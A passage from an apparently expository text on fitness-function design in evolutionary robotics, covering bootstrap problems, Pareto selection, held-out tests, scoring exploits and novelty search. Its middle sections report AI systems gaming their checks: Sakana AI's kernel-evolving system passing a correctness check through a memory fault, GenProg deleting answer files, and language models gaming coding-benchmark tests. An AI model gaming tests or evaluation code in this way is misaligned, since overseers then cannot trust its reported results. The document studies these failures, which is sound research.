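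The weights also interact. If the program awards the 10 points at every step in the zone, as the published sum implies, a robot could raise its score, up to a point, by waiting there before going to the goal, because each extra step would add 10 points and take only 5 from the bonus for arriving early. Meliani and colleagues do not report such behaviour, but the example shows how hard it is to foresee the combined effect of even five simple terms.

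Over 30 runs per maze, the new method reached the goal 93%, 100% and 70% of the time. Ordinary NEAT reached it 66%, 47% and 23% of the time, and the reinforcement learning method 63%, 17% and 7%. All three methods used the same score, so little can be learned about its quality from these results. The new method also received the direction of the goal as an input, while the other two received only eight readings of the distance to obstacles.

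## Scoring tasks that no early network can do, and tasks with several aims

If every network in the first population scores zero, a tournament picks its winner at random, and the children are on average no better than their parents. This bootstrap problem mostly affects aggregate scores.

The foraging task in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues, 2011) shows the difficulty. A simulated two-wheeled robot has 3,000 time steps to gather four balls, and its score is the number of balls in a basket at the end. One of the network's outputs controls a gripper, which holds a ball while the output is above 0.5 and releases it when the output falls below that. To earn its first point, the robot must find a ball, pick it up, carry it to the basket and release it there. A robot that carries a ball to the basket but never releases it scores zero, the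 same as one that never moves.

Suppose a random network has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each of these five steps. Its chance of completing all five is then 1 in 100,000. With random populations of 200, the size Pinville and colleagues used, a scoring network would appear about once in 500 generations. About 20 of the first 200 networks would find a ball, and two of those would pick it up, but the score doesn't reflect these differences, so selection cannot favor the networks that get further.

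Random drift sometimes gets a population to start improving. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, simulated six robots in a round arena with 18 lit beacons. A beacon went out when enough robots were within 25 cm of it at once, and the score was the fraction of beacons out at the end. When a beacon required two robots, several runs stayed at zero for many generations until a chance mutation produced some cooperation, and then scores rose quickly. When it required three, most runs never began to improve.

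### Partial credit, stages and easier surroundings

The most direct remedy is partial credit, such as points for finding a ball. The engineer has to choose which steps earn points and how many, and can easily get the values wrong. If each pick-up earns 3 points and each delivery earns 5, a robot that picks up and delivers one ball scores 8, while a robot that picks up three balls and drops them scores 9.

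Engineers can also start with an easier version of the task. Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, evolved networks to hunt prey in a simulated world. The hunter could sense prey only at short range. In the full task the prey got a head start and kept moving, so the hunter had to remember where the prey had gone. In the first stages the prey stood still after its head start, which grew longer with each stage. In later stages the prey moved, faster each time. The networks were nearly alike by the end of a stage, which left little variety for the next one, so at each change of stage Gomez and Miikkulainen took the best network and evolved a new population of small changes to its weights. Populations that faced the full task from the start tended to settle on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth. The staged populations produced better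 hunters, whose behaviour was also less tied to particular situations. The engineer has to divide up the task and decide when to move on, and if the jump between stages is too large, every network can score zero again.

Another option is to keep the score the same and make the surroundings easier. The foraging robot could start next to the basket with a ball in its gripper, so that it only has to let go to score. In later trials it would start further away, and eventually with an empty gripper. This is simple in a simulator but laborious with a real robot, and it doesn't always work well, as Floreano and Mondada found when they added obstacles to their battery arena.

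Partial credit can also be temporary. The program uses a tailored score until some networks can deliver a ball, and then counts only deliveries. The early points still influence which networks reach the second phase, but after the switch a robot can find its own way of delivering balls. The drawback is that many networks tie, because the score has only five possible values with four balls, and only two if it is pass-or-fail. If the switch comes when a single network has delivered one ball by luck, all the networks may soon score zero again, and selection can't distinguish between them.

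It is hard to tell from published work which remedy is best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most failed attempts were never published, and Trianni and López-Ibáñez admit that much research in the field concealed how laborious it was to find a score that worked. But heavy guidance does not seem essential. Nelson and colleagues found that the most complex behaviours evolved by 2008 combined three or four simpler ones, and three of the four studies they cite for this used scores with relatively little built-in knowledge.

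### Weighing speed against safety

Many tasks have several aims from the start. The usual way to get one number from two aims is a weighted sum. For a robot that should be both fast and safe, it is

F = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The table gives five invented controllers and their totals under three weights.

| Controller | Speed | Safety | w = 0.8 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
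|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | **0.65** | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.76** |
| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A wins if w is above about 0.67, C wins if it is below 0.375, and B wins in between. D does not win at any weight, although no other controller is both faster and safer. The engineer has to choose w before the run, usually without knowing which trade-offs are possible.

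Pareto selection uses no weights. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The program keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of controllers that no other controller dominates. In the example, B dominates E, so the program removes E and keeps A, B, C and D.

If the front has more members than the population has places, the program needs another rule for choosing which to keep. Trianni and López-Ibáñez used the size of the dominated region. On a chart of speed against safety, each controller dominates the rectangle between itself and the origin, and the four rectangles together cover an area of 0.54. Removing D would shrink that area by 0.02, removing A or C by 0.04, and removing B by 0.12. With room for only three controllers, the program would drop D.

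### Pareto selection in the corridor and at the beacons

Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared these methods by running each one 20 times in a simulated version of the Khepera corridor. One score multiplied speed, straightness and distance from obstacles, as Floreano and Mondada had done, but without the square root. In the Pareto runs, one aim was fast, straight driving and the other was distance from obstacles. The weighted sums combined the same two aims.

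With a weight of 0.2 on driving, evolution produced robots that avoided obstacles but did not get around the maze. With 0.6 or 0.8, it mainly produced robots that drove fast but did not avoid obstacles. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 gave better compromises, so a small change in the weight could determine whether a run was useful.

The multiplied score produced robots that drove fast and spun on the spot at every corner, always in the same direction. This got them away from walls quickly, but they became trapped in parts of the maze and covered less than 20% of it. Pareto selection also found slower robots that followed a wall and explored the maze far better. Neither aim measured exploration, and Trianni and López-Ibáñez could recognise the better robots only because Pareto selection had kept several kinds to compare afterwards.

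Pareto selection has its own drawbacks. The runs also kept useless robots from the two ends of the front, and somebody had to choose among the results. Selecting on the multiplied score more often produced robots that did well on both aims, because the whole search concentrated on that region. Trianni and López-Ibáñez expect that more generations would remove this difference, and they recommend a single score when a good one is available. Pareto selection also works poorly with many aims. If scores on different aims are unrelated, one random network beats another on both of two aims a quarter of the time, but on all of ten aims only about once in a thousand. Nearly every network is then on the front, which leaves little basis for selecting one over another.

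A second aim can also solve the bootstrap problem. For the beacon task, Trianni and López-Ibáñez added a second aim, the average share of beacons that each robot visited. A robot can score on this aim without help from the others. Visiting many beacons conflicts with waiting at one for partners, so a weighted sum of the two aims would have needed careful balancing. With Pareto selection, every run produced suitable controllers even when it took three robots to put out a beacon. When two were enough, the extra aim did not substantially change the number of beacons put out.

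### Network size as a second aim

Evolution creates no pressure to save resources, such as neurons, unless their use affects the score. *MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) tested what happens when network size does affect it. Its genomes hold rules for growing a network rather than a list of connections. A single cell divides on a small grid, releases simulated chemicals and gives rise to neurons, which grow connections along the chemical gradients. The task was CartPole, a standard test in which a network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The network needs four inputs and two outputs, so at least six neurons, and the grid had room for 100.

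In the first experiment the score depended only on how long the pole stayed up, averaged over several trials. In the second, the program multiplied that score by

P = 0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−λ(C − 50))

where C is the number of connections and λ is about 0.00073. Networks with 50 connections or fewer had no penalty. A perfect controller with 1,000 connections scored 0.9, and no penalty could take off more than a fifth of the score.

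| Neurons in the successful network | Balancing only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 8% | 78% |
| 9 to 50 | 3% | 20% |
| 90 or more | 89% | 2% |

With the penalty, 39% of runs ended with six neurons, the minimum for the task, and 33% with seven. The penalty was on connections rather than neurons, and a network of seven neurons has at most 49 connections, including self-connections, which is too few to incur the penalty.

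The change from 8% to 78% is less direct evidence about evolution than it seems, because without the penalty, 94 of the 100 runs had a perfect network in their random first population and stopped there. The 8% therefore mostly reflects what random growth rules produce, since selection had almost no chance to change the networks' size. The second experiment still shows that even a mild penalty can lead evolution to small networks that work. The digit-recognition experiment by Harp and colleagues is a better comparison because selection operated both with and without a term for the number of connections.

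CartPole has the opposite of the bootstrap problem. Glybovets and Medvid cite an earlier finding that more than 3% of networks with random weights can solve it, which would be about 15 in a population of 500. Selection has no basis for choosing between networks that all score perfectly, just as it has none when they all score zero. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar limit in longer runs, where scores level off because the fitness function no longer distinguishes between the networks.

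### Luck and held-out tests

Differences between scores can also be due to luck. A robot may start facing an open corridor in one trial and a wall in the next. Suppose two controllers would average 10 and 11 points over many trials, and single trials vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a bell curve and each controller gets one trial, the worse one scores higher 44% of the time. The typical error of an average over n trials is 5/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The worse controller still has the higher average 24% of the time with 25 trials each, and 8% of the time with 100.

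Selection makes the problem worse because it favors high scores, and the highest score in a population is usually partly luck. If 200 controllers were equally good, with a true average of 10, the best single trial among them would typically score about 24. A program that copies the best network unchanged and keeps its old score can preserve such a fluke for many generations. The repeat trials that Such and colleagues gave their ten best Atari networks guard against this. They added 300 trials per generation, whereas giving the whole population the same repeats would have added 30,000.

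Repeating a trial under the same conditions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show whether a controller works under other conditions. Engineers check this with held-out tests, which use situations that played no part in selection. Pinville and colleagues evolved networks to control a robot that saw two letters one after the other and then had to turn left or right at the end of a T-shaped maze. The situations differed in the size of the maze and the robot's starting position and direction. Networks scored in a single situation soon reached the maximum score. When the researchers tested the best of these networks in 180 situations, the median network succeeded in three.

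Scoring every network in all 180 situations, which seems the obvious solution, takes a lot of computation. Pinville and colleagues gave each method about 3.8 million trials per run and a population of 200. They counted a run as successful if its best network passed at least 150 of the 180 situations.

| Situations in which each network is scored | Generations | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
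| One | 19,000 | 0 |
| Ten, the same throughout the run | 1,900 | 6 |
| Ten, drawn again each generation | 1,900 | 12 |
| All 180 | 110 | 1 |
| One, with an estimate for the 180 | 10,000 | 14 |

Testing in all 180 situations gave the most accurate scores but left time for only 110 generations. Pinville and colleagues proposed the method in the last row, which tested only one network per generation in all 180. It then estimated how the others would do from how closely their behaviour resembled that of networks already tested, and used the estimate as a further aim in Pareto selection.

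Situations that influence selection are no longer held out, even if each network is tested in only a few of them. In the foraging task, one method scored networks in four situations, redrawn each generation from a pool of 30. Its best controllers collected a median of 2.13 balls across the pool, but only 0.74 in 600 new situations in a slightly larger arena. Testing in the new situations added only 0.05% to the 1.2 million trials that each run had used, because only the final controller was tested.

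## Networks that satisfy the score but not its author

Held-out tests can show that a controller works only in the situations where it was scored. They can't show that the score rewards the wrong behaviour, because that behaviour scores well in new situations too. A scoring exploit earns a high score without doing what the engineer intended. In reinforcement learning this is usually called reward hacking, a term that NIST, the US standards agency, uses for models that converge on unintended solutions with a high reward. Exploits differ from deception, in which the intended behaviour would earn the highest score but the search gets stuck on a lower-scoring one.

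Many of the best-known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts gathered through a call on mailing lists to researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. An exploit can arise because the formula leaves out part of what the engineer wants, because the simulator has a fault, or because the tests contain a pattern that nobody noticed. Each of these causes calls for a different repair.

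### A measure that leaves something out

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, and the neural networks that moved their joints. The score for walking was a creature's average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving forward.

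A creature can score for speed by falling over. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall tips over about its base, its middle ends up 5 metres to the side. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.5 metres per second, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Selection could therefore keep raising the score by favouring height, even if no creature could walk. The formula measured speed correctly but didn't specify how creatures should achieve it. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall and settle before scoring began.

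Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping with two different scores, but both failed. Krcah first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes a tall tower scored higher by standing still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as high. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot up into the air.

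In a real jump, every part of the body is off the ground at once. A third possible score is therefore the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest point, whichever block that point is on at the time. The table compares the three scores, using invented dimensions for the two tall creatures.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Lowest point at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
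| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 100 cm tower, stands still | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head, topples | about 60 cm | about 70 cm | near 0 |

Only the last column ranks the jumper first. Even that score would have been exploitable in Sims's simulator, where creatures evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together so that a bug in the collision code threw them into the air.

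### A fault in the simulator

In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train evolving robots and put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb up the walls and over the top. The cause was not the fitness formula but a little-known bug in the game engine, the ready-made software on which the developers had built the game. Once they closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

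Sims's swimming creatures exploited a less obvious fault. The simulator worked out movement in small time steps and assumed that speeds stayed constant within each step, a shortcut that mathematicians call the Euler method. The error is easy to calculate for a weight swinging back and forth on a spring. At each step its energy grows by the factor

1 + (ωh)²

where ω measures how fast the weight swings and h is the length of the step. With ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by 1% over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. With ωh = 0.1, it grows to 2.7 times its starting value. Sims's simulator was more complicated, but fast movement caused trouble there too. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water on energy that came from nowhere. After Sims fixed the simulator, other creatures evolved that swam by physically possible means.

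### An accidental pattern in the tests

Sometimes the formula and the simulator are both sound, but the tests reveal the answer. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) examines whether networks can learn something new without forgetting what they learned before. A simulated animal sees one food item at a time and either eats it or leaves it. Each season has four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animal sees each item once a day for five days. Summer and winter alternate for three years. The program decides at random which items are poisonous, so evolution cannot build the answer into the starting weights. After the animal eats, its network receives a reward or punishment signal, which can change the network's connections. The score reflects how often the animal chooses correctly, averaged over four lifetimes.

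In an early version, nutritious and poisonous items always alternated. According to Lehman and colleagues, networks evolved that scored high with almost no connections and ignored most of the input about which food was present. They reversed their latest result, so after eating something nutritious they skipped the next item and then ate again.

This shortcut may have outscored the intended skill. In the published schedule, an animal makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 120 choices. A network that alternates can make only one mistake, on the first item, before the punishment signal makes its choices match the food order. A network that tastes every item once and remembers it perfectly eats four poisonous items, two per season. If the early version used the same schedule, alternating would have produced 119 correct choices and learning the items 116. In one condition of the published experiment, selection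 also favoured networks with fewer connections, which would have helped the shortcut further. The fix was to randomise the food order without changing the score.

Randomising the tests is not always enough. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs and wanted to keep their copying rate from rising. The system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria switched to the random inputs of the normal environment, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing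 any program that outpaced its ancestors.

### Why selection finds exploits

The usual explanation is that the score is an imperfect proxy for the objective, selection depends only on the score, and an exploit is often easier to find than the intended skill. Each premise holds in many cases, but not all.

For some tasks, the score and the objective are the same. The AND example has only four possible input pairs, so a network that gets all four right computes AND. Babak Hodjat's team once suspected an exploit when evolution solved a multiplexer problem with what seemed to be too few rules. In a multiplexer problem, a program must pass on the right one of several signals. The team checked every possible case and found no errors. The solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Walking and jumping can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every case.

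Selection can widen a gap between what the score measures and what its author wants. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose that in an early population, walking can add 0.3 metres per second to a creature's speed and falling over can add 0.1. The fastest creatures will mostly be the better walkers. After some generations, mutation has made the bodies taller, and falling can add 1 metre per second, while walking has hardly improved. Now the fastest creatures are the tallest ones. The formula is the same, but its score has become a poor measure of walking.

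Tournament selection depends only on the score, but copying also affects what survives. Evolved computer programs tend to fill up with useless code, although no score rewards it. A random change to useless code does no harm, so programs with a lot of it more often produce copies that score as well as they do. Evolution therefore favours genomes that score well and whose altered copies also score well.

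The claim that exploits are easier to find is the weakest of the three. We can make it more precise by asking what share of all possible genomes produces a given behaviour. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici did this for two-wheeled robots that had to drive to a light. The textbook solution steers with slight turns to either side and needs finely balanced weights, so few genomes produce it. A far larger share makes the robot spin its way towards the light, and spinning often evolved. Spinning was not an exploit, because the robots did reach the light. They also got stuck in corners less often and coped better with differences in hardware, which suggests that a solution that is easy to find may also be a good one.

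The intended skill can also be easier to evolve than an exploit. Even some random networks balance the pole in CartPole, so a high score there hardly requires a loophole. Krcah's first score usually produced real jumpers and only occasionally towers. Some exploits are hard to find but raise the score so much that selection keeps them once they appear. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to play the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next, while the platforms blinked and the points kept increasing. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version.

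Gaming the score also seems more likely when the intended solution is hard to achieve. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures reward hacking by language models on programming problems, includes nine problems whose tests contradict the instructions or require an arbitrary answer. Models gamed the tests much more often on these problems than on the others. This is an extreme case because a correct program may fail such tests, and the models were not produced by evolution. Still, the result suggests that engineers should check whether the intended solution can earn a high score.

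### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Of its 27 headings, 11 concern badly specified scores or bugs, and the rest describe legitimate surprises and parallels with biology. These 11 cover walking creatures, program repair, lens design, geology and video games, so exploits are not confined to one simulator. But the collection cannot show how common exploits are, because researchers chose which stories to send in, the editors picked the most striking, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection is probably the most common surprise in the field, but this is an informed impression, not a measurement. Researchers also tend to leave failed scores out of their papers, which makes exploits look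 rarer than they are.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in benchmarks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. They audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading language models, given only the task description, could game the scoring of 323, or 16%. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent would exploit a loophole in ordinary work, and it may not carry over to evolved controllers.

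### Exploits as bug reports

An exploit can reveal a fault that the engineer would otherwise have missed. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Evolution almost immediately produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the program recorded this as no stress. Such forces would have been disastrous on a real aircraft, but the simulation exposed the error safely. Feldt went on to propose using evolution to test software, and that work helped to found a field now known as search-based software engineering.

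Zhong and colleagues have automated the same idea with a "hacker–fixer loop", which looks for exploits in a benchmark's scoring code and uses them to make the scoring harder to game, so nobody has to patch every task by hand.

Repairs can take many rounds, however. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the score. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. An exploit is also useful only if someone recognises it. Krcah's scores indicated excellent jumps, and he discovered the problem only when he watched the creatures. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at evolved behaviour regularly instead of relying on scores.

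### The AI CUDA Engineer

Evolved computer programs have many ways to exploit their tests, because they often have access to them. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a program's output was sorted, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it and every other candidate then received full marks.

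In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI met the same problem with language models. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves kernels, short programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The system evolves code rather than neural networks, and new versions are written by language models instead of produced by random mutation. A kernel must first match the output of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Its score is then its speed-up, PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Sakana AI reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those tasks and speed-ups of 50 or more for some operations.

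A Twitter user tested the kernels and found that some results were not genuine. The system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let a kernel avoid the correctness check. According to Sakana AI's paper, this happened in a small percentage of cases. The company said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, in a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It apologised and promised to revise the paper.

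In a follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. Without the flawed tasks the average was 1.49×, which gives an idea of how much the exploits had mattered. Individual exploits had produced false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

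All three sources of exploits were present. Some tasks compared the kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch program, so the speed-up was a poor measure of the kernel's quality. The memory fault was in the evaluation code, which serves as the simulator here. In other tasks the correct output hardly varied between tests, so a kernel could match it without doing the full calculation. The team built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures time in several ways. They also used language models to screen kernels before the final test on real hardware. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so they cannot replace the test.

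Sakana AI had also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, including incorrect ones, and later researchers have to account for exploits in it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, it reviews the archived kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that exploit the test or merely call PyTorch, until one passes.

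### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

Language models are usually fine-tuned, or trained further for particular tasks, often with reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) instead used evolution strategies to change all the weights of models with billions of parameters, using only 30 altered copies per round. They argue that this method is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

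The evidence comes from one experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, to give short answers. The reward measured only brevity, not correctness, so a model could score well with short but wrong answers. The comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO can include a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. The table gives the average reward and the drift, measured as KL divergence, which is zero if the model's answers are exactly as likely as before.

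| Method | Penalty β | Reward | Drift | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, smaller changes | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, larger changes | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

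With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, and the averages leave out the models that did this. A slightly stronger penalty stopped the problem. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without any penalty and never produced such strings. This is a practical advantage because engineers using GRPO have to search for a good penalty weight, β. But each setting had only four runs, and a method that hacked the reward in 30% of runs would still produce eight clean runs out of eight about 6% of the time.

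Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies avoid exploits because they improve the average score of many altered copies of a network rather than the score of a single network. Suppose a network with an exploit scores 1.0, but only one in ten of its altered copies keeps the exploit and the rest score 0.4. The copies average 0.46. If a network that gives sensible short answers scores 0.8 and its copies average 0.75, evolution strategies will favour the sensible network. They also point out that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word or symbol, which makes it more likely to find a word or symbol that earns an undeserved reward.

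The averaging argument applies only to fragile exploits. Almost any small change to one of Sims's towers produces another tower that falls over, so averaging over altered copies would not have helped. Evolution strategies found the Q\*bert exploits despite this averaging. Qiu and colleagues write that they lack direct evidence for their broader account of why the two methods behave differently. Their closing statement that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking goes well beyond what one experiment on brevity can support.

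Two replies question the related claim that evolution strategies change a model less. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on one dataset and did not thoroughly examine how models deteriorate as training continues. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a smaller model on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies caused less drift than GRPO on the first task, 0.21 against 0.38. But when the model was later trained on mathematics, its chemistry answers shifted by 0.62 with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, the model gained 2.2 points with evolution strategies and lost 1.3 with GRPO.

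These results concern drift and forgetting, so they do not contradict the finding on brevity. But they weaken a conclusion Qiu and colleagues draw from it, that models tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. A model that never exploits the reward can still lose its guardrails through changes outside the trained task. Testing the claim about reward hacking would take many more runs on rewards with known loopholes, including both loopholes that still work after small changes to the weights and loopholes that do not.

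## Scores that lead away from the goal, and rewarding difference instead

A score can rank the intended behaviour above every other and still lead evolution away from it, a problem called deception. Suppose a robot has to drive through a maze and scores higher the closer it ends up to the exit. Reaching the exit earns the highest score, but if a blind alley stops just short of the exit, robots that drive into it will outscore robots that have started along the longer, correct route. Selection then keeps the robots in the blind alley and discards the ones on the correct route.

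Engineers can tell deception from a scoring exploit by building the intended behaviour by hand, if they know how, and scoring it. If it beats everything in the population, the score is right but the search has failed to reach that behaviour. If some unwanted behaviour scores higher, that behaviour is an exploit.

### Deception and stepping stones

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube. To get free, a person first has to push them together, which seems to make things worse. A score that rewarded distance between the fingers would penalise this necessary first move. A network that makes a similar move is a stepping stone, because a better network can evolve from it even though its own score is low.

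"Deception" had an older, technical meaning, which David Goldberg based in 1987 on the idea that crossover assembles good genomes from short blocks that score well on average. A problem is deceptive in this sense if combining the best blocks does not give the best genome. For example, a genome of three digits, each 0 or 1, might score 8 with no 1s, 5 with one, 0 with two and 10 with three. Genomes that start with 0 then score 4.5 on average, and those that start with 1 score 3.75. The same is true of the other two positions. Choosing the digit with the higher average at each position gives 000, which scores 8, although 111 scores 10.

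Researchers disagreed about how much deception matters. Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some deception, while Grefenstette, and Mitchell and colleagues, argued in 1992 that its importance may be exaggerated. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not reach the objective in a reasonable time. That covers almost any hard problem, including those where all early scores are zero, so it can't be used to determine how common misleading scores are. Jones and Forrest proposed a measure in 1995 that is closer to the maze example. It compares a genome's score with its real distance from the goal, but calculating that distance requires already knowing how to reach the goal.

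The usual remedies for a misleading score have limits. Staged tasks, like those of Gomez and Miikkulainen, work if the engineer can identify the intermediate steps in advance. Keeping the population varied also helps, but selection still ultimately depends on that score.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley proposed leaving the objective out of selection. Their method, novelty search, rewards a network for behaving differently from earlier ones. They reasoned that a new behaviour may be a stepping stone even if it doesn't look like progress. The rest of the genetic algorithm stays the same.

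The designer first chooses a behaviour description. For the maze it consists of two numbers, the coordinates of the place where the robot ends up. After each trial the program compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The novelty of robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

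Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours, and dist is the squared straight-line distance between two end positions. If ρ(x) is above a set threshold, the program permanently adds the robot's description to the archive. The archive records where the search has been, so robots that return to old places earn little reward. A separate check stops the run if any robot has reached the exit.

Suppose four earlier robots ended at the positions in the table, three of them in a blind alley. The exit is at (6, 11), behind a wall. Robot A ends at (6, 9), in the same alley, and robot B ends at (9, 4), on the correct route. With k = 3, the novelty scores of A and B are as follows.

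| Earlier end position | Squared distance from A | Squared distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 8) | 2 | 32 |
| (5, 9) | 1 | 41 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 25 |
| (1, 2) | 74 | 68 |
| Average of the nearest three | 1.3 | 32.7 |

A score of 20 minus the distance to the exit would give A 18 points and B 12.4, so A would reproduce. Under novelty search, B reproduces instead. B's advantage lasts only until three more robots have ended within one unit of (9, 4). After that, a newcomer at that spot has a novelty of at most 1, and selection favours robots that end up somewhere else.

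Lehman and Stanley argue that the task limits the number of ways to be different, which might otherwise seem endless. Many different networks drive the robot into the same wall and therefore count as the same behaviour. A robot must eventually avoid walls to end up somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds structure, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

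### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. Two outputs turned it and drove it forward or back. They compared three ways of selecting networks, with the same NEAT settings for each. One used novelty. Another used

f = b − d

where d is the distance between the robot's end position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The third assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run, and a robot that finished within five units of the goal had solved the maze.

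The medium maze had blind alleys near the goal, but a robot could score higher by going part of the way along the correct route than by entering them. In the hard maze, the correct route led through areas with much lower scores.

| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average trials | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
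| Chance | 21 of 40 | Not reported | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, selecting by distance score succeeded in every run, while random selection succeeded in only about half. In the hard maze, the distance score did no better than random selection. (The paper gives its successes there as three in one passage and four in a later one, but the comparison holds either way.) Successful novelty runs in the hard maze took 35,109 trials on average. In a typical novelty run, the end positions were spread through the whole maze, while those from the distance score clustered in the blind alleys. All the runs used NEAT's division into species, which protects unusual networks, but this did not prevent the clustering.

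Novelty search also found smaller networks. In the medium maze its solutions had about 25 connections on average, against 67 with the distance score.

### Deciding what counts as different

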